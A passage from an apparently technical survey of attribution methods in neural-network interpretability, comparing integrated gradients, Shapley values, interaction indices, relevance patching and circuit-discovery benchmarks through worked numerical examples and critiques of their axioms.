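
Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in 2024 for using IG to measure how strongly features in one layer influence features in a later layer. The argument assumes efficiency, dummy, linearity and implementation invariance, then uses Friedman's theorem to narrow the options to monotone path methods and their averages. Because it relies on that theorem, it has the same gap that Lundstrom and colleagues found.

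A hidden layer's activations form a vector, which we can describe using any set of perpendicular axes. If we rotate the axes so that one points from the baseline to the activation vector, only the coordinate on that axis differs from its baseline value. The fifth axiom requires that coordinate to receive all the credit.

Take a layer with two activations, a = 3 and b = 4, and a baseline of zero. The new coordinates are

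u = (3a + 4b)/5 and s = (3b − 4a)/5

so the activation vector has u = 5 and s = 0. A linear target can't distinguish the paths. If the target is 2u + 7s, its rate of change with s is 7 everywhere, and s starts and ends at 0, so s receives 7 × 0 = 0 on any path.

Apollo Research's proof sketch uses a non-linear target, which in this example is essentially

F = u · e^(−s²)

The output at the activation vector is 5. It shrinks whenever s moves away from 0. On a curved path, s leaves 0 while u is small, which costs little output, and returns while u is larger, which gains more. Integration by parts gives the difference:

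credit to s = ∫ (1 − e^(−s²)) du

On a monotone path, a and b never decrease, so u never decreases either. The integral is then positive unless s stays at 0 throughout, which happens only on the straight line.

If a moves first, the path goes through (3, 0), where u = 1.8 and s = −2.4. The scores are about 1.85 for u and 3.15 for s, although s is 0 at both ends. Moving b first gives the same scores, and so does averaging the two orders. On the straight line, u scores 5 and s scores 0. Since no monotone path gives s a negative score, an average that includes any curved path gives s more than the 0 it should get. The argument therefore rules out such averages, which symmetry could not do.

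It does so by assuming that the path remains the same curve when the axes turn. The Shapley value could instead be recomputed in the new coordinates. Only u would then have to change, so u would receive the whole 5 and the axiom would hold. Requiring the same curve in every set of axes is a stronger condition. It nearly amounts to requiring the straight line, because few other curves can be determined from two end points without referring to any axes.

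Rotating the axes can also remove the interaction we wanted to divide. Take the product ab, and let u = (a + b)/√2 and s = (b − a)/√2. Then ab = u²/2 − s²/2, which has no term containing both u and s. At (1, 1), s = 0, so both methods give all the credit to u. Whether two parts of a layer interact therefore depends on the axes we use to describe the layer.

Apollo Research defends the axiom by arguing that hidden layers have no obvious preferred axes. This argument is more convincing for the residual stream than for the neurons inside an MLP layer, because the activation function acts on each neuron separately. Arora and colleagues found that circuits built from these neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the coordinates of the MLP layer's output, and they suggest that the neurons' special status explains the difference. If so, there is less reason for a method that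 scores neurons to treat all axes alike.

### Baselines and averages inside a network

Apollo Research admits it has no principled way to choose the baseline. Zero and the average activation over a dataset are both possible, but either can give neighbouring layers different totals.

Suppose a neuron applies ReLU to an input that is −1 on half the data and 1 on the other half. The average input is 0, which ReLU maps to 0, but the average output is 0.5. When the input is 1, the scores from the earlier layer add up to 1 − 0 = 1, but the neuron's output is only 0.5 above its own baseline. A zero baseline causes the same mismatch with a sigmoid, which returns 0.5 when its input is 0.

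Taking every layer's baseline from one run on a contrasting prompt avoids this mismatch, because the network computes each layer's baseline from the previous one. But the scores then depend on which prompt the researcher picked, and many behaviours have no obvious contrasting prompt.

The fifth axiom makes it necessary to average over data. For a single input, the direction of the activation vector always receives all the credit, which doesn't show which features the network reuses across inputs. Apollo Research therefore combines the scores for many inputs by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, but concedes that the result doesn't satisfy efficiency.

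For example, suppose one feature scores 3 on the first input and −3 on the second, while another scores 1 on both. The output changes are then 4 and −2. The features' average scores are 0 and 1, which add up to the average output change of 1, but the first feature's average is 0 only because its scores cancel. The root mean squares of the scores are 3 and 1, which show the first feature's effect but add up to 4, while the root mean square of the output changes is about 3.16.

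### A game between query, key and value

In their circuit search, Saurez and colleagues apply the Shapley value to their game between a head's query, key and value. With S standing for the worth of the players taken from the clean prompt, the query's share is

φ_Q = ⅓(S_Q − S_∅) + ⅙(S_QK − S_K) + ⅙(S_QV − S_V) + ⅓(S_QKV − S_KV)

The four fractions come from counting the six orders in which the query, key and value can arrive. The query arrives first in two of them, last in two, second after the key in one, and second after the value in one.

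In a three-player version of the earlier attention example, the weight rises from 0.2 to 0.8 only if the query and key are both clean, and the value rises from 1 to 3 as before.

| Clean players | Worth |
|---|---|
| None, query only, or key only | 0.2 |
| Value only, query and value, or key and value | 0.6 |
| Query and key | 0.8 |
| All three | 2.4 |

The formula gives the query ⅙ × 0.6 + ⅓ × 1.8 = 0.7. The key also receives 0.7 and the value receives 0.8, for a total of 2.2. When the attention weight was a single player, it received 1.2 and the value received 1.0. Splitting the weight into query and key lowers the value's share by 0.2, because three players now share the interaction term of 1.2. Shapley's axioms don't determine whether a head should be treated as two players or three.

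Saurez and colleagues use these Shapley shares to weight edges. For each of the three channels, they compute the fraction of the relevant signal that an earlier head or other component supplies. They multiply each fraction by its channel's Shapley share and by the later head's importance. For example, if an earlier head supplies 60% of the query's signal, 10% of the key's and 5% of the value's, it receives 24% of the later head's importance in total, using the shares above rescaled to sum to 1. If all the credit went to the value channel, the earlier head would receive 5%.

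The shares also help classify heads. In GPT-2 Small, the query dominates in Name Mover heads and the key dominates in S-Inhibition heads. But the game measures only a head's direct contribution to the answer. S-Inhibition heads act mainly by changing the queries of Name Mover heads, so their shares may not describe their main effect.

*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) gives the query, key and value a third of the credit each, whatever the head does. In the example, the earlier head would then receive 25%, almost the same as with the computed shares. The method recovers known connections in the IOI circuit. Among the heads that feed the queries of Name Movers, S-Inhibition heads typically rank first, while among those that feed the keys, their median rank is 10. But each ranking covers only one channel, so the fixed third multiplies every candidate's score equally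 and can't change the order.

### Relevance patching

Relevance patching (RelP) uses the formula of attribution patching but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). It treats attention weights, the divisors in normalisation layers and one factor of each activation function as constants. Because the attention weights are constant, all the credit in attention goes to the values they multiply. RelP splits the credit for each product in a gated MLP layer equally between the two factors.

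The equal split at gates can change which nodes enter a circuit, because nodes from all layers are ranked together. Without the split, a contribution that passes through three gated MLP layers could double at each layer and count eight times, while one that goes directly to the output would count once.

Arora and colleagues, who developed RelP independently, prove that the equal split restores efficiency when credit is measured from zero. Efficiency can fail when the score uses the difference between two prompts. For a gate that rises from 0.2 to 0.8 and a signal that rises from 1 to 3, the rule gives ½ × 3 × 0.6 = 0.9 to the gate and ½ × 0.8 × 2 = 0.8 to the signal. These are half the patching effects, and they add up to 1.7, but the product of gate and signal rises by 2.2.

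Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested how well RelP approximates activation patching, using 100 pairs of IOI prompts and eight models. The largest reported improvement was for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, where the correlation with activation patching rose from 0.006 for attribution patching to 0.956 for RelP. GPT-2 has no gated MLP layers, so this improvement must come from RelP's rules other than the equal split. The gains for attention outputs were smaller.

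Two further experiments compared RelP with IG on subject-verb agreement. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that RelP's circuits in the small model Pythia-70M were about as faithful as those from IG with ten steps, and took a fraction of the computation to find. For circuits of single neurons, RelP did somewhat better.

Arora and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B, with 300 pairs of prompts to find each circuit and 40 to test it. They also measured how much of the behaviour remained after they removed the circuit. (Circuit researchers call this test completeness, but it is unrelated to the completeness axiom.) RelP beat ten-step IG in almost all settings, and about 200 neurons came close to a perfect score on both tests. The equal split might explain why RelP's advantage was larger on Llama than on Pythia, since only Llama has gated MLP layers. But the models also differ in size and in other parts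 of their design, and Arora and colleagues didn't run RelP without the equal split.

### Benchmark results

Saurez and colleagues compared their method with EAP and EAP-IG on four models, using the two MIB measures. The table shows their CMD values averaged over the models, excluding GPT-2 Small on multiple-choice questions because it has no circuit for them.

| Task | EAP | EAP-IG | Method with Shapley weights |
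|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.028 | 0.013 | 0.033 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.040 | 0.035 | 0.063 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 0.080 | 0.047 | 0.097 |

EAP-IG has the lowest average on each task, so averaging the gradient seems to help. The third method has higher values, but it also replaces gradients with a geometric comparison and leaves out indirect effects from earlier tokens, so its results aren't evidence against the Shapley value.

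Seth and colleagues include CD-T, a version of contextual decomposition for transformers, in a test on the indirect object identification (IOI) task in GPT-2 Small. One column shows results when activations outside the circuit are replaced with values from the contrasting prompt, and the next shows results when they are replaced with zero. The last column shows what share of the 15 circuit heads in a hand-made list appear among the method's top components.

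| Method | Faithfulness, contrasting values | Faithfulness, zeros | Known heads found |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.000 | 0.883 | 60% |
| EAP-IG | 1.000 | 0.698 | 60% |
| CD-T | 0.894 | 1.000 | 0% |

CD-T scores best or worst depending on what replaces the activations outside the circuit. Its circuit is faithful even though its top 15 components, 12 of which are MLP layers, include none of the known heads. EAP beats EAP-IG when the outside activations are replaced with zeros, contrary to the averages in the previous table. These results come from one random seed, so small differences may not appear with other seeds.

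Arora and colleagues report that RelP is the best attribution method they tested on MIB. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) takes a similar approach. It keeps EAP's edge scoring and changes only the backward pass, to approximate the effect of removing several attended positions together. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) extends MIB to single neurons and retunes IG and gradient times input before comparing them with its own method. It finds that the methods' rankings differ mainly on MLP layers.

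None of these experiments changes only the rule for dividing a product. EAP and EAP-IG differ in where they take the gradient. RelP changes the treatment of attention, normalisation, activation functions and gates all at once. Saurez and colleagues compute weights for the query, key and value, while Chen and colleagues fix each at one third, but neither group tests the other's weights in its own method.

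Chen and colleagues vary a single rule in one test, but that rule divides a sum. They split a head's credit among the tokens it attends to, first by attention weight alone and then by what each token adds to the output. The marker at the start of the text receives the most credit on 32% of IOI prompts under the first rule and on none under the second.

The earlier MambaLRP experiment isolated the effect of a product rule by comparing three treatments of one gate, but it scored inputs instead of circuit components. A similar test for circuits could run RelP on Llama three times, with the gate's credit split equally, given entirely to the signal, or allowed to double. The prompts, baseline and selection procedure would have to stay the same. Even then, faithfulness would depend only on which components each rule selects, much as removal scores depend only on how the inputs are ranked.

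## Can an interaction be reported without being split?

Every method so far gives one score per component, so it has to divide joint terms among the components. An explanation can instead give groups their own scores. For 2a + 3b + 4ab with both inputs at 1, it would list 2 for a, 3 for b and 4 for the pair, without dividing the 4 between a and b.

Such a list can show effects that single scores hide. In *Explaining Explanations*, Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) use a network whose output is high when exactly one of two inputs is on and low otherwise. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients (IG) gives both inputs a score of 0 when both are on, just as it does when both are off. The formula a + b − 2ab behaves like this network. At (1, 1) its group scores are 1 for a, 1 for b and −2 for the pair, which show that each input alone raises the output and that their interaction cancels both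 increases.

### A unique account of all groups

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that a complete list of this kind is unique. They consider methods that score every group of inputs, and they assume four axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores of all groups add up to the change in output.
- Dummy: a group scores zero if it contains an input that the function ignores.
- Weak linearity: if a group scores zero on a function G, adding G to F doesn't change the group's score on F.
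- Baseline test: if the output is constant whenever all inputs outside a group are at their baseline, the group scores zero.

Exactly one method satisfies all four, and it gives each group its dividend. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use the term "synergy function" for this dividend as a function of the inputs' values. The theorem covers every function of continuous inputs, including functions with kinks where IG is undefined.

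The proof takes one group S at a time. Let F_S be the function F with all inputs outside S frozen at baseline. The difference F − F_S is zero whenever those inputs are at baseline, so S scores zero on it by the baseline test. By weak linearity, S then has the same score on F as on F_S. Since F_S doesn't depend on inputs outside S, only S and its subgroups can have nonzero scores on it. If we know the subgroups' scores, efficiency determines the score of S. Starting from single inputs, we can work up to groups of any size.

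If we fill in numbers, one of Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's examples becomes F(a, b) = 5 + 2a² + 3 sin b + 4ab². With a zero baseline, the constant is F(0, 0) = 5. Holding b at 0 and subtracting the constant leaves 2a² as a's own term, and holding a at 0 in the same way leaves 3 sin b as b's. The remaining 4ab² belongs to the pair. If b's baseline is 1 instead, a's own term becomes 2a² + 4a and the pair's becomes 4a(b² − 1).

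The axioms don't include symmetry because no term has to be shared. The result depends mostly on the baseline test, which is debatable. In the product abc, the pair a and b scores zero because the output is constant when c is at baseline. But a circuit researcher usually starts from the clean run, where c has its actual value and a and b do interact.

The list of terms therefore depends on whether we add inputs to the baseline or remove them from the actual input. In the running example, the joint term went from 4 to −4 when we counted losses instead of gains. For 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, adding inputs gives a single three-way term of 24, while removing them gives 24 for each factor, −24 for each pair and 24 for all three. Each list adds up to the whole change and is the only one that satisfies the axioms for its direction. Splitting the joint terms with the Shapley value removes this dependence on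 direction, because each input gets the same score either way.

### What happens to groups above the size limit

Twenty components form 1,048,576 groups, including the empty one. A list that long is useless as an explanation, so most methods cap the group size. With a cap of two, there are 20 single scores and 190 pair scores. For these 210 scores to still add up to the output change, the method has to divide every term with three or more members among them. Methods that do this are called interaction indices.

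The Shapley–Taylor index gives every group below the cap its own dividend and splits the dividends of larger groups among groups exactly at the cap. With a cap of two, it scores a pair by putting all the inputs in a random order, measuring the pair's interaction when only the inputs that precede both are present, and averaging over all orders. For the product 2 × 3 × 4, the last two factors in each order receive the whole 24, so each of the three pairs receives 8 on average.

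The scores add up in each order separately. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) points out that any other weighting of the orders would therefore also satisfy efficiency. The equal thirds come from symmetry, as the equal halves did for single scores.

Faith-Shap chooses scores that predict the worth of every coalition as closely as possible. The prediction for a coalition is the sum of the scores of all singles and pairs inside it. The predictions must be exact for the empty and full coalitions, and the scores minimise a weighted sum of squared errors over the rest. In 2 × 3 × 4, the full coalition is worth 24 and every other coalition is worth 0. If each factor gets score s and each pair gets score p, efficiency requires 3s + 3p = 24, so p = 8 − s. The weights are equal when there are three inputs, so we minimise s² + (2s + p)², which is s² + (s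 + 8)². This gives s = −4 and p = 12. The squared errors total 96, compared with 192 for the Shapley–Taylor scores.

Integrated Hessians, the method of Janizek and colleagues, applies IG to its own scores. For the product ab, IG gives a and b a score of ab/2 each. Each score is itself a product of a and b, so a second application splits it into ab/4 due to a and ab/4 due to b. The part of a's score due to b and the part of b's score due to a add up to the pair's score, ab/2. Each factor keeps the remaining ab/4 of its own score as a solo effect. For abc, each factor keeps 1/9 of the product and each pair receives 2/9.

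The table compares these indices with the older Shapley interaction index, all capped at pairs.

| Index | 2 × 3: pair | 2 × 3: each factor | 2 × 3 × 4: each pair | 2 × 3 × 4: each factor | Sum for 2 × 3 × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Taylor | 6 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 24 |
| Faith-Shap | 6 | 0 | 12 | −4 | 24 |
| Integrated Hessians | 3 | 1.5 | 5.33 | 2.67 | 24 |
| Shapley interaction index | 6 | 3 | 12 | 8 | 60 |

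### The axiom that sets each index apart

All four indices satisfy linearity and dummy and treat interchangeable inputs alike. These conditions, together with efficiency, determine the scores of single inputs but not of groups, so each index needs a further condition. *SHAP-IQ* (2023) gives the characterisations of the three indices derived from the Shapley value.

The Shapley interaction index satisfies a recursive axiom instead of efficiency. The score for a pair of inputs a and b is a's Shapley value when b is always present minus its value when b is always absent. In 2 × 3 × 4 these values are 12 and 0, so each pair scores 12. The scores are hard to interpret because they lack efficiency. For a product of n inputs, *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* calculates that the pair scores alone add up to n/2 times the output. For a majority vote among three inputs, every pair scores 0 and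 the trio scores −2, although any two inputs can decide the vote.

Shapley–Taylor keeps efficiency and adds the interaction distribution axiom, under which a group smaller than the cap receives nothing from terms larger than itself. *Faith-Shap* argues that this leaves too little for the smaller groups. Its example is a team of 11 people in which a person working alone produces nothing. In a team of two or more, each person adds 1 unit and each pair subtracts 0.2 through friction. The full team's output is 11 − 55 × 0.2 = 0, and Shapley–Taylor gives every person and every pair a score of 0. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair about −0.19, close to the 1 and −0.2 used to define the example.

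The best-fit condition distinguishes Faith-Shap, but it also has a drawback. Each factor of 2 × 3 × 4 scores −4, even though switching a factor on never lowers the output. The −4 is not the effect of a factor alone, which is zero.

Integrated Hessians differs from the other methods even when no term exceeds the cap. For ab, it reports a solo effect for each factor, though neither has one. This violates a version of the baseline test that Lundstrom and Razaviyayn state for capped methods. They fix the problem by assigning singles and pairs their own terms first and applying Integrated Hessians only to what remains. The pair then receives all of ab, while abc is still divided into ninths. However, an input's solo effect is no longer guaranteed to equal its IG score minus half of each of its pair scores, a property Janizek and colleagues wanted.

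Integrated Hessians uses gradients, so its shares depend on exponents. For a product of powers, they come from applying IG's monomial rule twice. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn construct an index, Sum of Powers, that is also sensitive to exponents but, like Shapley–Taylor, assigns terms larger than the cap to groups of the maximum size. It gives 3/8 of a²bc to the pair a and b, 3/8 to a and c, and 1/4 to b and c, whereas Shapley–Taylor gives each pair 1/3.

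Integrated Hessians uses second derivatives, which are zero wherever they exist in a ReLU network because the network is piecewise linear. The method therefore finds no interactions in such a network, so Janizek and colleagues replace ReLU with the smooth function softplus after training. They compared two sentiment classifiers on the sentence "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT, a small transformer, rated it positive and had a positive interaction between "not" and "bad". A simpler convolutional network rated it negative and had mostly negative interactions, such as the one between "movie" and "bad".

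### Estimating only the large terms

A cap is unnecessary if few groups matter and we can find them without listing the rest. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) does this by hiding parts of the input, recording the model's output, and fitting a function with a small number of joint terms. It works on inputs with up to about 1,000 words or sentences, whereas earlier software for interaction indices handled only about 20.

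SPEX's terms are coefficients from the Fourier transform for functions of on–off inputs, not dividends. Each coefficient belongs to a group of inputs and multiplies a term that depends on whether the number of group members present is odd or even. In the running example, the coefficients are 3.5 for the empty group, −2 for a, −2.5 for b and 1 for the pair. Multiplying the pair's coefficient by 4 gives its dividend, 4. Kang and colleagues prefer Fourier coefficients because random variation in the model's outputs stays small in them, while the alternating sums that define dividends can amplify it.

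To avoid searching through all the groups, SPEX chooses its masks with an error-correcting code, like those used to send messages over noisy channels. One set of masks groups the coefficients into bins and sums each bin. If large coefficients are rare, many bins contain only one large coefficient. Shifting the masks then flips that coefficient's sign in a pattern that identifies the inputs in its group. For 100 inputs and groups of up to five, this takes about 20,000 runs of the model, compared with about 79 million possible groups.

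HotpotQA is a set of questions whose answers require several sentences from different Wikipedia articles. On an example with 128 sentences, the largest three-way term that SPEX found for a small Llama model joined exactly the three sentences that people had marked as necessary. Kang and colleagues also gave GPT-4o mini a trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, and the model answered wrongly 92.1% of the time. Shapley values attributed most of the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative four-way term that joined both occurrences with "pulling" and "lever", and Kang and colleagues suggest that the model had overfitted to the familiar version of the puzzle.

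*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of model runs about tenfold. The method fits decision trees to the model's outputs on masked inputs and computes the Fourier coefficients from the trees. About 200 coefficients were enough for film reviews and image captions. On the paper's four datasets, the fitted function predicted the outputs for new masks about 15% to 25% better than a linear model with one coefficient per input.

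The saving relies on a hierarchy that Butler and colleagues observed. When a group has a large Fourier coefficient, more than 80% of the groups formed by dropping one member also have large ones. The dividends need not form a hierarchy, however. The product 2 × 3 × 4 has only one nonzero dividend, but all eight of its Fourier coefficients have size 3, so a pure three-way term looks perfectly hierarchical in the Fourier representation. Finding which components act only together therefore requires converting the coefficients to dividends first.

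Butler and colleagues also treated attention heads as the players, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on multiple-choice history questions. They set the absent heads' outputs to zero and measured accuracy. In each of three blocks of layers (1–3, 14–16 and 30–32), the heads they kept using joint terms gave higher accuracy than those chosen by the linear model. Interactions mattered more in the later layers, especially between heads in the same layer. Heads in the same layer run in parallel and cannot feed one another, so their joint term must arise where something later combines their outputs. The accuracy measure can also contribute, since an answer counts as right or wrong however narrow the margin.

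Both methods have limits that their developers acknowledge. SPEX can fail when many groups matter, and the decision trees do worse when large terms have no large subgroups. Both teams also find that people take longer to interpret joint terms than single scores.

### Attention as a table of pairs

Inside an attention head, some interactions can be written out without any estimation. The raw score between two tokens is the product of a query and a key. Apart from normalisation, each is a sum of contributions from earlier components. Suppose two components contribute 2 and 1 to the query, and two contribute 3 and −1 to the key, all along one direction. The raw score is 3 × 2 = 6, and multiplying out gives one entry per pair:

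| | Key contribution 3 | Key contribution −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Query contribution 2 | 6 | −2 |
| Query contribution 1 | 3 | −1 |

The table shows which feature of one token matches which feature of the other, and no entry has to be split. But the table grows quickly with depth. A head in the last layer of GPT-2 Small reads from 132 earlier heads, 11 MLP layers and the embedding, so its table has 144² = 20,736 entries for every pair of tokens.

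In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen and colleagues sum such a table along one side. They score a component's interaction with a later head by taking what the component adds to the head's raw attention scores through the key and measuring its spread across the tokens the head can attend to. They use the spread because adding the same amount to every raw score leaves the attention weights unchanged. To test the interaction scores, they removed one component's output from the input of all later attention layers and measured how much worse the model predicted text. In Pythia-6.9B, the rank correlation within layers between interaction score and damage to prediction was 0.86. For attention and MLP layers together, it ranged from 0.72 to 0.96 in models from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The test adds up each component's scores over all later heads, so it is stronger evidence for the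 totals than for the score of any single connection.

The table also stops before the softmax, where each raw score affects every weight. Each weight then multiplies a value, which brings in a third component.

### Circuits whose edges join several nodes

A circuit diagram could show this three-way product as an edge joining a query, a key and a value. In the earlier game between these three players, the output rose by 2.2. The dividends are 0.4 for the value alone, 0.6 for the query and key together, and 1.2 for all three. A reader can't tell from the Shapley shares of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8 that the query and the key each do nothing alone.

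Reporting the terms unsplit also lets the reader predict the effect of combined interventions. Patching the query back to its old value removes both terms that include it, so the output falls by 0.6 + 1.2 = 1.8. Patching the key back as well does not lower the output further, because the same two terms are already gone. Adding the Shapley shares would instead predict a fall of 0.7 for the query alone and 1.4 for both. Negative joint terms also reveal components that duplicate each other, which a search that removes one component at a time can miss.

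Leaving interactions unsplit gives no simple ranking of heads. A head may belong to many edges, some positive and some negative, and removing the head removes all of them. Choosing a small circuit therefore means choosing its heads together, which Butler and colleagues do with integer linear programming.

Tracing a circuit back through several layers is harder still. If ten earlier components contribute to each of the query, key and value, and we ignore the softmax, the three-way edge expands into 1,000 triples. When those components contain products of their own, the groups grow again at each layer. Chen and colleagues split the interaction into fixed thirds, so every edge connects only two nodes and their graph stays readable.

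## Do axioms for fair division suit the explanation of a mechanism?

Suppose two small networks each take two inputs that are either 0 or 1. One computes AND, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, and the other computes OR, which outputs 1 if at least one input is 1. When both inputs go from a baseline of 0 to 1, both outputs rise from 0 to 1, and the Shapley value gives each input 1/2 in either network. But if we then switch one input off, the AND network's output falls to 0, while the OR network's stays at 1.

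### The same scores for AND and OR

In the AND network, neither input changes the output alone, so the whole dividend of 1 belongs to the pair. For inputs of 0 and 1, OR equals the earlier function that returns the larger input, so its dividends are 1 for each input and −1 for the pair. Splitting the pair's dividend equally gives each input 1/2 in both networks, from 0 + 1/2 in AND and 1 − 1/2 in OR.

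| | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Dividend of each input | 0 | 1 |
| Dividend of the pair | 1 | −1 |
| Shapley value of each input | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Effect of adding one input to the baseline | 0 | 1 |
| Effect of removing one input | 1 | 0 |

Group scores differ between the two networks, but scores for single inputs can't if they satisfy efficiency and symmetry. In both networks the two inputs are interchangeable and the output rises by 1, so each input must get 1/2. Integrated gradients (IG) also gives each input 1/2 if the networks compute ab and a + b − ab.

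The AND and OR networks are also each other's dual game, since removing one or both inputs lowers the AND network's output by 1, just as switching on one or both inputs raises the OR network's output by 1. The Shapley value gives a game and its dual the same scores, so it can't show whether an output needs both inputs or just either one. Someone trying to disable a behaviour has to know which, because if two attention heads score 1/2 each, patching one is enough in the AND case and achieves nothing in the OR case.

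*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) discusses an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton. A beetle grows long wings if it lives at a certain temperature and carries at least one of two mutations. Lipton would explain the long wings by the temperature, because they can't develop without it, whereas neither mutation is necessary. For a beetle with both mutations, the Shapley value partly agrees, giving 2/3 to the temperature and 1/6 to each mutation. For a beetle with only one mutation, it gives 1/2 to the temperature and 1/2 to the mutation, although Lipton would still name the temperature. Kumar and colleagues argue that people select causes in this way and don't divide an outcome among all of them.

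### Do the scores have to add up?

In the comments on *Interpretability*, Apollo Research's 2024 post in favour of IG, one sceptic rejected the efficiency axiom in particular and doubted that any reasonable method could satisfy it. The sceptic also saw no reason to care about the gradient at the baseline, and had the same doubts about attribution in general, including in decision-making. The authors replied that efficiency normalises the scores, and that numbers without a bound hardly count as attributions. Both sides described their views as tentative.

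The reply is too strong, because efficiency fixes the sum of the scores without limiting their size. In the advertising example, revenue rose by $299, but price received a score of about −$2,397 and clicks about $2,696. Bounding the scores requires another axiom. If the output never falls as the inputs move away from the baseline, non-decreasing positivity keeps every score at zero or above, and efficiency then keeps each score at or below the total.

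A better argument for efficiency is that it makes the size of a score meaningful. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn point out that a score of 3 can be read as 3 units of the actual change in output only if the scores add up to that change. Efficiency also prevents the double counting that can distort a circuit search.

But efficiency makes scores depend on how many components do the same job. If 20 components can each produce an output alone, each receives 1/20 of the credit. Leave-one-out gives each 0. A reader can't tell from either score that each component is sufficient.

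Duplicates also change the scores of other components. Suppose an output needs both A and B, so each receives 1/2. If the network also contains C, a copy of B that can take its place, A's share rises to 2/3 even though A's role is the same, and B and C receive 1/6 each. Kumar and colleagues derive the same effect for inputs that always have equal values in the data. They warn that two fairness audits of the same model could reach different conclusions because one of them counts a stand-in for a sensitive feature as a separate input.

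Real networks contain this kind of redundancy. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for circuits that perform the indirect object identification (IOI) task, and penalised each new circuit for reusing edges from earlier ones. Two of the circuits they found have 1,158 and 1,289 edges but share only 96. Each gets every answer right with all other edges set to zero. They also found a circuit of three edges, and could still find good circuits after excluding any one of the three.

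However, the two larger circuits are not simple duplicates. Keeping only the edges outside the first circuit lowered accuracy to 46%, about the same as guessing between two names. Those edges include 1,193 of the 1,289 in the second circuit, so either the 96 shared edges are important or the other edges interfere. An edge's effect therefore depends heavily on which other edges are active, and a single averaged score does not show this.

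### Do a gate and its signal have equal standing?

When people divide profits, symmetry is a matter of fairness, because two people who contribute the same amount should get the same share. A gate can't be treated unfairly, so symmetry needs a different justification inside a network. The usual one is that if two components have the same effect in every coalition, we have no reason to credit one more than the other.

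We know more about an attention weight and a value than their coalition worths. With a zero baseline, a weight of 0.8 gets a score of 1.2 under the equal split if the value is 3 and −1.2 if the value is −3, although the weight passes on 80% of the value in both cases. A researcher who wants to know what information a head copied may reasonably give all the credit to the value.

A defender of symmetry can reply that the product is zero without the weight, so the weight's contribution should have the same sign as the output. It is also harder to say which factor is the signal in Llama's gated MLP layers than in attention, because the gate's activation function has no upper limit, so the gate can enlarge the other factor as well as shrink it. The moneybag example also supports giving the gate some credit.

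In 2019, Christopher Frye and two co-authors proposed a compromise that averages over only the orders of arrival in which causes come before their effects. Under this rule, if B causes its copy C, B keeps its full credit, C gets none, and A's score doesn't change. Kumar and colleagues object that the scores become sensitive to how much causal knowledge the user supplies.

We know the causal order in a network because we know which layers feed which. But the inputs determine everything that follows, so if we score inputs and hidden units together, the inputs get all the credit. The proposal also doesn't help with a gate and a signal that the network computes in parallel, because neither causes the other. Both orders are still allowed, and averaging over them again gives an equal split.

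### What does it mean to add two games?

Kumar and colleagues quote a textbook by the game theorists Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein, which calls additivity "not nearly so innocent as the other two" axioms, symmetry and dummy. They argue that the sum of two games has no particular meaning, and that additivity serves mainly to rule out all but one value.

To see what the additivity axiom contributes, they drop it and consider a rule that splits the change in output equally among all inputs that affect it. For 2a + 3b with both inputs at 1 and a zero baseline, each input gets 2.5. They concede that this rule is useless for a linear model, where the Shapley value gives each input its coefficient times its distance from the average. Additivity is therefore valuable when the model is additive.

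Kumar and colleagues object to how the Shapley value treats models that multiply their inputs. If the inputs are independent and each averages zero, every input gets an equal share of the product, regardless of its size. For example, inputs of 100 and 0.01 have a product of 1, and each receives 0.5. They consider this as uninformative as equal shares would be for a linear model.

Additivity isn't responsible for this result, though. The product is a single joint term, so efficiency and symmetry already require equal shares.

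Adding games also has a clearer meaning for networks than it does in economics. Two games with the same players can be two outputs of the same runs, such as the logits for "is" and "are". Additivity and its extension to scaling then make the scores for the logit difference equal to the scores for one logit minus the scores for the other. This is useful because researchers often explain logit differences. Scores for probabilities can't be calculated from scores for logits in this way, because the softmax is not linear.

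### States the network never meets

The dummy axiom gives zero to a component that has no effect on the output under any combination of values, including combinations that don't occur in practice. Suppose a network computes a + 5b(1 − a), and a is 1 on every real input. The output is then 1 whatever b is. But with a zero baseline, the Shapley value also uses the combination a = 0, b = 1, where the output is 5. When a and b are both 1, b receives 2.5 and a receives −1.5. IG gives the same scores. The dummy axiom doesn't prevent this because b affects the output when a = 0, even though that state never occurs.

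Kumar and colleagues give a more common example. If one input of a model is the product of two others, replacing some of the three and keeping the rest usually produces an impossible combination. The model was not trained on such inputs, but its output on them still affects the scores. They also describe work by Dylan Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate on real data but behave differently on the artificial inputs that a popular Shapley program uses, so that the explanations look fair.

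One remedy is to fill in the absent inputs with values that are plausible given the present ones. This avoids impossible combinations but can credit an input the model doesn't use, if that input predicts one it does use. Some researchers welcome this because it can expose a stand-in for race in a lending model, while others consider it a paradox. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between impossible combinations and credit for unused inputs a catch-22.

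Another objection relies on a logical definition of relevance. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) calls an input relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of input values that guarantees the prediction. The paper proves that for functions with true-or-false inputs, an irrelevant input can receive a higher Shapley value than a relevant one. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) suggests that this happens because Shapley values treat every set of inputs as acceptable, like coalitions in a game, even though some sets should not count in an explanation.

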